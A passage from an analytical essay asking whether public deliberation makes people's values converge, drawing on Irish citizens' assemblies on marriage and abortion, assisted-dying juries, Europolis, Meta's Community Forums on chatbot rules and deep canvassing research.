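Critics of bringing hostile groups together worry that it will remind everyone which side they are on. Two of the Omagh organisers took this worry seriously in a 2008 report available from the Community Relations Council. They wrote that people need equal footing and a shared task, as in the contact hypothesis, but must also get to know each other as individuals and be willing to revise their stereotypes. When these conditions are not met, contact can make attitudes worse. They also thought it plausible that children who grow up secure in a school of their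 own community would find it easier to be tolerant later.

Trust rose among both Catholics and Protestants in Omagh, and in Belgium the people who met the other group came to think better of it, so neither result looks like hardening. But the organisers of a Deliberative Poll provide most of these conditions, so we can't infer much from their success about an unmoderated meeting in a town hall. The Colombian groups talked without a moderator's help, and their discussions broke down as often as they recovered. The wider record is mixed. Pow and Garry cite a 2012 study by Magdalena Wojcieszak in which polarization and prejudice between groups rose after deliberation, and later work by Juan Ugarriza and Enzo Nussio which suggests that discussion achieves little where people don't already have a minimum of trust.

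The complaint that these forums don't change who holds power is harder to answer. None of them could decide anything, and Pow and Garry concede that low stakes may have helped to keep theirs civil. The Omagh poll has the best claim to have had an influence. Newcastle University's *Informing Education Policy in Northern Ireland* quotes a senior official of the Catholic schools' council who was sure that the poll had helped a plan for six schools of different denominations to share a former army barracks. The plan won government support in 2008 and planning permission in 2013. The university wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its research, so it had a strong reason to look for influence, but officials outside the project backed it up.

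Even there, the people who ran the schools were less supportive of integrated schools than parents were. In the 2008 report, 69 percent of the deliberating parents supported having more integrated schools, while 43 percent of the representatives of schools and education bodies opposed it. The parents' day of discussion could inform these representatives, but it gave parents no way to overrule them.

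### Criteria first, constitution second

Choosing the agenda is also a form of power. McEvoy (2023) distinguishes between letting citizens choose from options that others have defined and letting them help frame the agenda and the values behind a constitution. Todd, Deane and McEvoy have since tried the second approach in a project on the Irish border. From October 2024 to April 2025, they developed what they call a deliberative café (*Political Visions from the Grassroots*), in which people from both communities and both sides of the border discuss the island's constitutional future.

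The cafés approached the constitutional question indirectly. According to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Translocal Deliberation*, the organisers started with women from four rural constituencies because they expected the women to share everyday experiences and problems. Over four day-long meetings and a shorter evening one, the women worked from those problems towards shared criteria for judging the constitutional options, including a united Ireland and a reformed Union.

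This comes close to a deliberate attempt to build meta-agreement, and it keeps the constitution on the agenda instead of replacing it with schools. But it was a trial of a method, with participants chosen partly for their openness to discussion, and could not show how the method affects opinion. The criteria may also miss what divides people most. Unionists and nationalists could agree that a constitution should deliver good hospitals and safe streets, and even agree on which option would deliver them, but still want different national flags.

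## Citizens' assemblies on same-sex marriage, abortion and assisted dying

In April 2013, a convention of Irish citizens and politicians voted by four to one to open marriage to same-sex couples. Four years later, an Irish citizens' assembly voted by an even larger majority against keeping the constitutional ban on abortion. Voters approved both changes in referendums, in 2015 and 2018. Citizens in France, Jersey and England have since considered assisted dying (helping seriously ill people to end their lives), and most also wanted the law to change.

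If discussion leads people to agree on moral questions, that agreement should appear in these assemblies. But the members voted on laws, and people can support the same law for different reasons. They may also agree on how much the law can demand of people who disagree, as when someone thinks abortion is wrong but doesn't want the state to forbid it. Or they may agree on whether it is wrong to have an abortion or to help someone die. Only this last kind of agreement would settle the moral dispute, although a shared reluctance to coerce people is also a value.

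### Marriage in 2013

Ireland's Constitutional Convention had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman. A polling company picked the citizens from the electoral register to balance sex, age, region and social class, and the parties nominated the politicians. The members spent one weekend on same-sex marriage (Convention on the Constitution, 2013). Barristers explained that Irish courts had always understood marriage as the union of a man and a woman, and that any change would raise the question of who counts as a child's parent. Gay rights and civil liberties groups then had half an hour to argue for same-sex marriage, and the Catholic bishops, an evangelical alliance and a Catholic lay order had half an hour to argue against it.

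On the Sunday, 79 members voted for same-sex marriage, 19 voted against and one had no opinion. They voted 78 to 17 for wording that would require parliament to legislate, rather than merely allow it to. They also voted 81 to 12 for new laws on parentage and guardianship if marriage changed. At least two people who had not voted for same-sex marriage must have supported those laws, presumably because they thought the children of such marriages would need protection anyway.

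The members voted only at the end, so the result can't show whether the weekend changed their minds. The published totals also don't separate citizens from politicians. The constitutional law blog I-CONnect called the large majority "not unexpected". According to the Irish Examiner's *Campaigners hail 'milestone' for gay marriage equality*, conservative and Catholic groups had expected it too, but thought the result of a referendum would be much less certain.

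At least one member changed his mind and later told journalists about it. A man had abused him when he was a boy, and he had associated gay men with abusers until he got to know a young gay man at the Convention. He seems mainly to have dropped a false belief about gay men, and had presumably cared about protecting children all along.

Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) records that 62 percent of Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in May 2015. The Convention's support did not guarantee success. On the same day, voters rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, which the Convention had also recommended, by almost three to one.

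Irish opinion had been growing more liberal for decades. Voters rejected divorce in 1986 and narrowly accepted it in 1995. Parliament decriminalised sex between men in 1993 and introduced civil partnerships in 2010. About 67 percent of voters approved the abortion ban in 1983, and 66 percent voted to remove it in 2018. Most of this change happened among people who had never taken part in an assembly, so a vote near the end of that period is weak evidence of an assembly's effect.

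### The ballots on abortion

The ban came from the Eighth Amendment, which gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's. The Citizens' Assembly considered it over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. Its members were 99 ordinary citizens, and a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, chaired it. According to the Houses of the Oireachtas (2017), Ireland's parliament, the members heard from medical, legal and ethical experts and from advocates. Women affected by the abortion laws also gave personal testimony.

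Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted on the Eighth Amendment in stages, by secret ballot. The Assembly's *Ballot 1* asked whether to keep the amendment in full, and a majority for keeping it would have ended the voting. Donegal Woman (2017), a local news site, reported a vote of 79 to 12 against keeping it in full. Members then voted on what should replace it. The Irish Times' *citizens assembly on eighth amendment holding final session* gives the result as 51 to 38, which matches the 57 percent that The Journal reported for leaving abortion law to parliament. The losing option would have put provisions on abortion, and any rights of the unborn and of the pregnant woman, into the constitution.

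The majority shrank from 87 percent to 57 percent when members had to say what they wanted instead. Someone could support either option whether or not they thought abortion was usually wrong.

The last ballots covered the grounds on which abortion should be lawful. The percentages in this table come from the Assembly's published results, and the time limits from spunout's *Major reforms proposed to Ireland's abortion laws*.

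| Ground for abortion | Members who would allow it | Time limit recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Physical risk to the woman's life | 99% | Allowed after 22 weeks |
| Serious risk to her physical health | 93% | Allowed after 22 weeks |
| Fatal foetal abnormality | 89% | Allowed after 22 weeks |
| Rape | 89% | 22 weeks |
| Serious but non-fatal foetal abnormality | 80% | 22 weeks |
| Risk to her health, physical or mental | 78% | 22 weeks |
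| Social or economic reasons | 72% | 22 weeks |
| No reason required | 64% | 12 weeks |

Irish law already allowed abortion when the woman's life was at risk, so the near-unanimity in the first row is less impressive. The members were more divided on the rows further down the table. If the same people voted in each ballot, at least 23 percent opposed keeping the Eighth Amendment in full but did not support abortion on request.

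The votes show that at least a quarter of members would allow abortion after rape but not on request. The foetus is the same in both cases, so these members can't have decided purely on what they thought a foetus was. They may have believed that it has a serious claim to life, but that a woman who had been raped should not have to carry the pregnancy. Other members thought no reason was necessary, and a few opposed abortion even after rape. Nothing in the results suggests that five weekends of discussion had led members to a single moral position.

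Members also disagreed about time limits. Those who supported abortion on request split almost evenly between a 12-week and a 22-week limit, with a few wanting no limit. Of all members, about 36 percent opposed abortion on request, 31 percent supported it up to 12 weeks and 33 percent supported it beyond that. But if everyone preferred limits closer to their own, 12 weeks would beat every alternative in a majority vote, just as natural gas would beat coal and wind in the Texas example. Such single-peaked preferences can produce a stable compromise without agreement on what a foetus is owed. Most members accepted fatal foetal abnormality as a ground for abortion, but The Journal reported that only 59 percent wanted no time limit in that case.

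### What members thought before they voted

The best evidence on whether the Assembly changed anyone's mind comes from Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020), in *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*. They surveyed members on the Saturday and Sunday of each weekend, but the organisers had to approve their questions and didn't let them ask about abortion until the third weekend. That weekend, eight members agreed that the constitutional position on abortion should stay as it was, 26 were undecided and 55 disagreed.

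By the end of the fifth weekend, members had on average become slightly more liberal. The change was statistically significant among the 74 people who answered both the first and last of these surveys (p = 0.026). It came mainly from people who had been undecided, though the few conservatives moved in the same direction. Members without a university degree changed more than graduates, while those who said they knew little about the subject changed no more than others. So opinions on the constitution converged on what Farrell and colleagues describe as a highly liberal position.

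That convergence is hard to interpret. There was no control group, and Ireland was debating the Eighth Amendment at the time. Farrell and colleagues also say they can't tell whether undecided members learned something from the discussion or drifted towards the majority, as Sunstein's law of group polarization would predict. And because the survey statement was about the constitution, a member could reject the existing ban because it applied after rape, without moving towards anyone else's view of abortion in general.

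Conservatives were also scarce from the start. In the third weekend, 9 percent of members opposed change, compared with 23 percent in a national telephone survey of 1,029 adults taken around the same time. Some conservatives might have changed their minds during the first two weekends, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. When members were asked in the first weekend whether the constitution in general needed changing, only 5 percent opposed change, compared with 22 percent of the public. Opinions on that question were closely related to views on abortion.

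The recruiters went door to door and met their targets for sex, age, class and region, but they had no target for opinion. They told people that abortion would be on the agenda and turned away anyone who had campaigned on it or intended to. The press was covering the repeal campaign heavily at the time, and Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives felt out of step with the national mood and opted out.

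As a rough correction, suppose opponents of change had made up 23 percent of members instead of 9, none of them had supported abortion on request, and everyone else had voted in the same proportions as before. Support would have fallen from 64 percent to about 54. The Assembly would probably have made the same recommendation, but by a much narrower margin.

The opponents who did attend don't seem to have felt shut out. *Perceived discourse quality in the Irish Citizens' Assembly deliberations on abortion* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2022) found that members' sense that they could take part in the conversation rose particularly among the "pro-life" minority. *Measuring epistemic deliberation on polarized issues* (Suiter, Farrell and colleagues) found that Assembly members spoke about abortion with more "cognitive complexity" than politicians and experts did at the parliamentary committee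 that took up the issue next. People who reason in a more complex way may understand an opponent's position better and still reject it.

### Did the Assembly sway the referendum?

The parliamentary committee voted 14 to 6 for repeal and accepted abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks. According to The Journal, the committee rejected the Assembly's position on non-fatal foetal abnormalities. In May 2018, on a turnout of 64 percent, 66 percent of voters approved an amendment that left abortion law to parliament.

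Farrell and colleagues cite survey research that found voters who knew more about the Assembly were more likely to vote Yes, and they suggest that the Assembly may have influenced better-informed voters. But people who already wanted reform had more reason to follow an assembly that was recommending it, so their support may have led them to learn about the Assembly. Farrell and colleagues also report that thirteen opinion polls before the referendum averaged 65 percent for change, almost the same as the result. Support for repeal was already 62 percent in the national survey taken before the Assembly voted.

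The Assembly probably had more influence on politicians than on voters. Its proposals were more liberal than most commentators had expected, and the committee used them as its starting point. A government that had avoided the subject could point to 99 ordinary people who had studied it and wanted change. This political effect was important, but it didn't require many voters to change their minds.

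### Assisted dying in France, Jersey and England

The French prime minister asked a Citizens' Convention on the End of Life whether the existing rules suited every situation or needed changing. Its 184 members met over nine weekends between December 2022 and April 2023. About 76 percent supported some form of assisted dying and 23 percent opposed it.

Supporters disagreed about what to allow. About 40 percent of those voting wanted patients to be able to choose between assisted suicide, in which the patient takes the drug, and euthanasia, in which someone else gives it. Another 28 percent wanted euthanasia only as an exception. Supporters generally insisted that patients make the request freely, be checked for their capacity to decide, and receive medical and psychological support. Opponents feared for vulnerable people and argued that France had not properly applied its existing law, which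 allows doctors to sedate some dying patients until death.

Yet 92 percent of the members who voted on the final report approved it. Members on both sides could approve it because it set out both positions and called for better palliative care, which almost everyone wanted. This is a good example of people agreeing on what divides them, similar to List's meta-agreement, though approving an accurate report requires less agreement than placing all the options along a single dimension.

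Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, held a citizens' jury in 2021. Eighteen of its 23 members supported assisted dying, with strict safeguards, for adult residents who were terminally ill or suffering unbearably. In 2024, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, commissioned a jury in England. Twenty of the 28 people who voted wanted to change the law, seven did not and one was undecided. Supporters wanted to prevent suffering and let people choose how they died. Their main conditions were that the person be terminally ill and have the capacity to decide. Opponents' worries included pressure on vulnerable people and misuse of the law.

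Polls in France and Britain had long shown majorities for legalisation, so these votes are roughly what one would expect if discussion had changed nobody's mind. People could still have changed their minds in both directions, but the votes can't support a claim of convergence.

Many of the conditions are meant to make the law tolerable to people who disagree with it. The French law lets health professionals refuse to take part, so doctors who think euthanasia is wrong can live under the same law as those who think it is merciful. This works less well when opponents believe the practice harms someone else. A person who thinks a foetus has the same right to life as a child can't be satisfied by permission not to have an abortion herself. In her view, leaving the decision to each woman already assumes that a foetus lacks that right. Marriage is the easiest of the three cases because two men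 can marry without their neighbours giving anything up, though members of the Irish Convention raised religious freedom in faith schools and left it off the ballot.

Assisted dying falls between same-sex marriage and abortion. The choice may be the patient's own business, but the French minority and many British opponents worried that other patients might feel they ought to die. Whether patients would feel this pressure is partly a factual question. Experience in countries that allow assisted dying could reduce disagreement about it, but would not remove the objection that doctors should never help to end a life.

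### Where the laws stand

France's National Assembly adopted its assisted dying law on 15 July 2026, by 291 votes to 241 with 29 abstentions, after the Senate had rejected it three times, as Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports. Patients must be adults who can express a free and informed wish. They must have a serious, incurable illness at an advanced stage, and suffering that treatment can't relieve or that they find unbearable. A doctor decides after consulting other professionals, and the patient must then wait at least two days before confirming the request. The Constitutional Council upheld the law with some reservations on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026), but the law did not take effect immediately, as RTL's *Fin de vie* (2026) explains.

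Jersey's parliament passed its assisted dying law by 32 votes to 16 in February 2026. *Assisted dying has been legalised in the first jurisdiction* (Curphey, 2026) reports that the law received Royal Assent in July and that the government expects the service to open in late 2027. The law is narrower than the jury's proposal because it excludes people who are suffering unbearably but are not dying. It covers people with a terminal illness who have six months to live, or twelve if the disease is neurodegenerative (The Irish Times, *Assisted dying close to becoming law in Jersey*, 2026). The Isle of Man's separate bill received Royal Assent in October (Curphey, *Isle of Man's Assisted Dying Bill granted Royal Assent*, 2026).

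Assisted dying remains illegal in England and Wales. The House of Commons backed a bill by 314 to 291 in 2025, but opponents in the House of Lords proposed more than 1,200 amendments to delay it until time ran out. On 11 September 2026, the Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 to 270. Hendrix (2026) reports in *U.K. Parliament rejects bill to allow assisted dying for the terminally ill* that supporters will try again, but that analysts expect no full attempt before the next general election, due in 2029.

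Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) gives some of the opponents' reasons, which differed in kind. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and member of parliament, said he was wrong about as often as right when judging whether a patient had six months to live. Better methods of prognosis might answer that objection, but they could not answer the head of the Catholic Church in England and Wales, who called the bill "wrong in principle". Janet Daby, who had supported the earlier bill, said she had never been entirely comfortable with her position and had been having nightmares about death.

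Members of parliament had spent two years on the subject, far longer than the Nuffield jury, and they voted according to conscience instead of party. They were still almost evenly split, with a different majority from the year before. Lobbying and letters from constituents make parliament a poor model of calm reflection. Even so, the vote is a reason not to assume that thoughtful people would come to agree with the 20 jurors out of 28. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* argues that the subject deserves more than the procedure for bills introduced by individual members.

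### Do assemblies always reach liberal conclusions?

All five of these bodies supported the more liberal law. One possible explanation is the organisers' choice of witnesses. *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, by the British anti-abortion group SPUC, points out that the witnesses included a doctor from BPAS, which provides abortions, and a researcher from the Guttmacher Institute, which supports access to them. Governments also choose the topic, and asking whether a law should change can make keeping it look like a failure to act.

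The organisers had answers to much of this. In the Convention on the Constitution's *Conclusions and final recommendations*, the chairman writes that the organisers chose both the independent experts and the advocacy groups so that each side had a fair hearing. Members of the later Assembly could vote to keep the Eighth Amendment before considering anything else. They also had some control over the questions. The University Times' *citizens assembly overwhelming endorses dramatic increase in abortion access* (2017) reports that a series of changes to the ballot's wording and structure delayed the vote. Laffoy promised that her report would include "dissenting voices", according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*.

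These are reasonable replies to the charge that the proceedings were biased, but giving each side equal time can't make up for having fewer than half as many opponents as a representative sample would contain. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming and suggest recruiting by opinion as well as by age and sex, as organisers did for British assemblies on Brexit in 2017 and climate change in 2020. Recruiting by opinion would correct the proportions, but conservatives who agree to spend five weekends discussing abortion with strangers may still be unusually open to persuasion.

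The choice of topics could also explain much of the pattern. Governments tend to call an assembly when the public has become more liberal than the law and politicians are nervous about changing it. A representative sample of the public would then vote for the liberal option even if discussion had no effect. None of these five bodies considered tightening a permissive law, which would be a much better test.

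The evidence is mixed on whether discussion itself favours liberal positions. Some researchers think it does, either because people hesitate to voice conservative views or because they become better informed. Finns with restrictive views on immigration became more permissive after talking in mixed groups. But in Manchester, a weekend of discussion about crime did not change average support for the death penalty, and in Dallas, Democrats turned against several of their own party's spending plans. In 2023, another Irish citizens' assembly came one vote short of recommending that cannabis be legalised, though it wanted the state to treat drug use mainly as a health problem.

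Irish voters have also refused to follow an assembly in a liberal direction. In March 2024, 68 percent voted against an amendment on the family and 74 percent against one on care. A citizens' assembly on gender equality had recommended changing both parts of the constitution, but the government wrote its own wording, which many people who wanted reform disliked.

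## Europolis and the Meta Community Forums: discussion across countries

If reflection makes values converge, discussion should also bring the values of people from different countries closer together. This is a harder test than discussion within an Irish citizens' assembly, whose members live under the same laws and follow much the same news.

To test whether discussion brings countries' values closer together, researchers need the same questions and a control group in every country. They then have to compare the gaps between countries, because views can shift in every country while the gaps stay the same.

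Organizers also have to decide who talks to whom. In mixed groups, people hear the reasons of people from other countries, but they may also converge because they want to get along with the others in the room. In parallel groups, people talk only with others from their own country. If the views of these separate groups still move closer together, the same arguments probably persuaded people in each country, although the briefing papers they all read could also explain the convergence.

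### Two Europe-wide polls

The first Deliberative Poll to cross national borders took place in Brussels in October 2007. Fishkin, Boucher and Monceau (2009) describe how 362 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union spent a weekend discussing social, economic and foreign policy through interpreters. According to Open Society Foundations, one of the poll's backers, participants from the 12 newer member states and the 15 older ones generally started with different opinions but "tended to converge". They also turned against further enlargement of the Union. This comparison is relevant to whether values converge, but it covers two blocs rather than individual countries, and it is weak evidence unless people who only answered the surveys stayed further apart.

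Europolis followed in 2009, just before the European Parliament elections, with 348 participants from the same 27 countries. According to *Europolis and the European public sphere* (Fishkin, Luskin and Siu, 2014), the organisers randomly assigned participants to 25 mixed groups but limited the number of languages in each. Interpreters covered 22 languages so that people could discuss climate change and immigration in their own language. Afterwards, 84 percent said the other participants had respected what they had to say, even when they disagreed.

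On a 0-to-1 index of openness to immigration, participants' score rose from 0.583 at the first interview to 0.618 at the end of the weekend, then fell to 0.602 after the elections. The control group's score barely changed, from 0.545 to 0.539. Support for the Greens more than tripled over the weekend.

These averages combine participants from every country, so they don't show whether national differences shrank. Breaking them down by country would not have helped much, since each country had only 13 participants on average.

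Europolis participants came to feel more European. Sanders found that their average answer to a question about this rose from 7.11 to 7.53 out of 10, while the control group's rose from 6.76 to 6.83. But participants were not significantly more willing to let the EU make decisions. Out of four policy areas (unemployment, climate change, immigration and crime), they wanted the EU to handle an average of 1.58 before the event and 1.64 afterwards.

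Sanders also tested whether opinions had changed because participants learned facts, had good discussions, felt pressure to conform or found certain sources helpful. Of 72 possible effects, four were statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. But he had only participants' own ratings of the discussions and arguments. Fishkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Gerber and others coded what people said in the groups and found that reasoned arguments did move opinion on whether to legalise illegal immigrants. So arguments probably explain part of the change, even though Sanders's surveys could not detect their effect.

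### Meta's forums and the automated moderator

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since sponsored much larger exercises called Community Forums. The 2022 forum dealt with bullying and harassment in shared virtual spaces, or the "metaverse". It produced data on 6,342 participants in 32 countries, who spoke 19 languages and met in more than 2,000 small groups. In the 2023 forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats the 2023 forum as four independent deliberations, because each country had its own sample and deliberated separately in its own language.

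Stanford ran the discussions with software, described in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), instead of human moderators. About ten people join a video call and queue to speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. The software prompts people who have stayed silent, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and takes the group through a list of proposals with arguments for and against each. Participants vote on whether they have discussed a proposal enough to move on, and at the end they choose questions for a panel of experts. The designers call the platform "AI-assisted" because it leaves these decisions to the group. Unlike some newer systems, it does not write statements for the group to endorse.

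Participants rate the platform at least as highly as human moderators, but 45 seconds is probably too short for the kind of personal story that sometimes rescued a discussion among former fighters in Colombia.

Meta's role matters for interpreting the results. The Behavioural Insights Team, which designed and ran the 2023 forum with Stanford, describes it as "sponsored by Meta". Meta chose the four countries, and Democracy Technologies reports that the company devised the forums to collect public input on questions about its products. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials. Meta published the results, and Broxmeyer (2024), writing on Meta's behalf in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says it did so to benefit other companies, researchers and governments.

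These safeguards make slanted briefings less likely, but they can't broaden a narrow agenda. Participants could say how humanlike a chatbot should be or what data it should use, but none of the proposals addressed whether companies should offer artificial companions at all.

Another forum, in October 2024, brought together 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, and particularly how much agents should personalise their actions and how they should interact with users. The results came out in April 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* lists the press coverage, including a headline about openness to AI's usefulness and growing concern about chatbots replacing human relationships. None of the five countries had taken part in 2023, so comparing the two forums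 can't show whether opinion in any country changed.

### Opinion mixing

Goyal and colleagues used the data from 2022 and 2023 to measure whether the same people still disagree in the same way after discussion.

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. After discussing it, they might answer 4, 5 and 6, or they might answer 6, 5 and 4. The spread shrinks by the same amount either way, but only in the second case does their order reverse, with the proposal's strongest opponent becoming its strongest supporter.

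Kendall's tau (τ) distinguishes the two cases. Take every possible pair of people and check whether the one who gave the higher rating before still gives the higher rating afterwards:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Three people form three pairs. If their answers become 4, 5 and 6, all three pairs keep their order and τ is 1. If they become 6, 5 and 4, all three pairs reverse and τ is −1. If they become 4, 6 and 5, only one pair reverses and τ is 1/3. Because τ depends only on order, it is still 1 when everyone moves up the scale by the same amount, or moves the same fraction of the way toward the group's average. Goyal and colleagues call reordering "opinion mixing", so a lower τ means more mixing.

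Some mixing happens between any two surveys, so the table compares discussants with the control groups. It gives the median across all questions in each forum.

| | 2022, discussed | 2022, control | 2023, discussed | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

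On 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 (97 percent) and 41 of the 44 in 2023 (93 percent), tau was lower among those who had taken part in discussions. The large standardised effect sizes, −1.64 and −1.83, measure how consistent the difference was across questions, not how far people moved.

The size of the effect is easier to judge from the share of pairs that keep their order, which is (1 + τ)/2. In 2022 that share was 65 percent in the control group and 62 percent among discussants, and in 2023 it was 69 and 66 percent. Discussion therefore reversed two or three more pairs in every hundred, in addition to the 35 in 2022 and 31 in 2023 that reversed without it.

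Goyal and colleagues take the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their opinions instead of drifting together towards the majority. That is plausible, but someone can go from supporting a rule less than others do to supporting it more just by learning that it costs less than she thought, without changing her values.

### Convergence without discussion

The control groups' results are more important for studying convergence. The variance of their answers fell on nearly every question, although they had read no briefing, heard no experts and met no other participants. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to panel conditioning. Careless answering can't easily explain it, since it would make the second set of answers vary as much as the first.

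In 2022, the opinions of people who took part in discussions drew closer together on 43 questions and spread out on 28. Compared with the control group on the same question, their variance typically ended up 4.0 percentage points higher in 2022 and 1.7 points lower in 2023.

In the 2022 Meta Community Forum, participants' opinions converged on most questions after discussion, but opinions in the control group, which only filled in two surveys, converged more. Without a control group, a researcher would have wrongly attributed the participants' convergence to discussion.

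The same problem affects older findings. In the 21 polls covered by *Deliberative Distortions*, the standard deviation within groups fell by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 6 or 7 percent fall in variance in Meta's control groups is equivalent to a fall of about 3 percent in the standard deviation, or roughly 0.01 if it starts near 0.3. If participants in the older polls reacted to a second survey as Meta's control groups did, much of the small fall in those polls may not have come from discussion.

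Goyal and colleagues also measured how far people with unusually high or low ratings moved back towards the average. They used the correlation between people's first answers and the change in those answers, with the sign reversed. Discussants scored 0.591 in 2022 and 0.564 in 2023, compared with 0.582 and 0.526 for the control groups. Two sets of random answers would score 0.71, so only the difference between discussants and the control group is informative, and it is small.

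Goyal and colleagues studied what persuades people, using discussions from a 2021 event with 617 participants at 38 American colleges and universities. They used language models to rate 6,232 statements for support of the proposal, novelty, and whether the speaker backed up the point with examples or anecdotes. In groups where speakers were more supportive, opinion moved further towards the proposal, even among people who had said nothing about it. This link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but novelty made no detectable difference.

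The researchers conclude that justifying a point matters more than saying something new. But a vivid anecdote could earn the same justification score as a careful argument. The event also had no control group, and speakers in some groups may have sounded supportive because the briefing had already persuaded them.

### Where the four countries ended up

Goyal and colleagues pooled all the countries in each forum, so their results can't show whether the countries moved closer together. Chang and colleagues published tables for the 2023 forum that can show this. Here are the percentages in favour of five proposals, before and after discussion.

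| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots meant for information should be predictable | 71 → 76 | 63 → 75 | 70 → 75 | 71 → 76 | 8 → 1 |
| Informed users may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 | 12 → 1 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user doesn't know | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 | 11 → 13 |
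| Chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise replies | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 | 37 → 33 |
| Chatbots should be humanlike | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 | 10 → 14 |

Much of the apparent convergence between people who never met in the first two rows came from Germans making up their minds. On predictable chatbots, the share of Germans who said they didn't know fell from 14 to 3 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in support.

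After discussion, fewer Germans were undecided about romance, but the German participants had also started with an unusually low average rating, 3.77 out of 10 against 4.83 in the German control group. Discussion raised their average to 4.31, which was closer to the other countries but still below the control group.

Support for using past conversations without the user's knowledge fell in every country, and the fall was significant compared with the control groups everywhere except Germany. The arguments seem to have had much the same effect in separate discussions in different languages, but the countries remained as far apart as before.

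The countries disagreed most about using people's online activity, and that disagreement barely narrowed. Requiring users' permission raised support to 58 percent in Germany and 83 percent in Brazil, which gave the proposal a majority in all four countries but left a gap of 25 points. On whether chatbots should be humanlike, the Spanish went from the least favourable to the most favourable, so discussion created a difference that hadn't been there.

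The published averages also allow a rough test across all 35 proposals that both participants and control groups rated from 0 to 10. Among participants, the gap between the highest and lowest country averages on each proposal shrank from a mean of 1.15 points to 0.99, and it narrowed on 23 of the 35 proposals. In the control groups, the mean gap grew slightly, from 0.89 to 0.94.

This is some evidence that discussion brought the four countries closer together, and it is more interesting because they deliberated separately. But the participants started further apart than the control groups and ended up about where the control groups were. YouGov, the polling company that recruited everyone, had assigned people who expressed interest to either the forum or the control group. Only 39 percent of those invited to the forum came, while 74 percent of the control group completed its second survey.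 The people who came may have differed from their compatriots in ways that faded once they had thought about the questions, in which case the narrowing was due as much to who attended as to what they learned.

### Chatbot rules as a test of values

Comparing ratings between countries assumes that a given rating means the same thing in each country. Before the discussions, Brazilians gave the highest average ratings of the four countries both to making chatbots inoffensive by default and to letting all chatbots say offensive things as long as users are informed. Someone could consistently hold both views, but a general tendency to agree with survey statements would produce the same pattern. Translation is another problem, because "offensive" and "humanlike" may not have exact equivalents in Portuguese or German.

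The samples also left out people whose outlook might differ most. YouGov recruited from opt-in online panels, and participants talked by video. About 60 percent of them had already used ChatGPT or something similar by October 2023. Weighting the results by age, sex and education can't show what people without internet access would have said. A chatbot user in São Paulo may have more in common with one in Berlin than with a farmer who has never been online.

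Most of the proposals were also about how a product should work. A devout Catholic and an atheist can both want an information service to be predictable, but their agreement is almost no evidence of how either would weigh individual freedom against duty to family.

One proposal came closer to a conflict of values: that chatbots should draw on the perspectives of a user's national organisations regardless of those organisations' human rights records. Brazilian support fell from 54 to 44 percent and German support rose from 28 to 30, which nearly halved the gap between them. A version that excluded views that were inconsistent with human rights or marginalised some groups had between 61 and 70 percent support in every country.

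This is limited evidence of agreement that human rights should limit deference to national opinion. The fall in Brazil was not significant compared with the control group, and the proposal let each participant decide what counts as a violation of human rights. People in all four countries could support the exception and still disagree about whether it covers abortion, blasphemy or the death penalty.

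## Deep canvassing and moral reframing: conversations at the door

Deep canvassing uses long, non-judgmental doorstep conversations based on exchanging personal stories, and campaigns mostly use it to win support for unpopular groups. Canvassers hope to move people in a particular direction, whereas the organisers of Deliberative Polls and community forums try to give people balanced information and then see what views they reach.

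Only one side is trying to persuade, so a success shows that a voter's attitude can change, but not that she and her opponents would come to agree if they all kept talking. A canvasser for the other side might have moved her just as far the other way. Still, the canvassing experiments are unusually well designed, and feelings about outgroups are probably closer to people's values than opinions about power plants or chatbot rules are.

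### The retracted study

According to Scientific American, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. Dave Fleischer, who founded the Center's Leadership LAB, told The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, that voters remembered only what they themselves had said and that the canvassers were nice.

In 2014, the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, who reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser changed attitudes for at least nine months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, tried to repeat the study, failed, and set out their doubts about LaCour's work. Green asked *Science* to retract the article, which it did on 28 May 2015. According to PBS, LaCour denied the accusations but said he had no proof because the original data no longer existed.

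Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their own experiment in Miami. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) presented their result as a sign that the retracted article had been right. That overstates the result, because the new experiment was about transgender people, not same-sex marriage.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep
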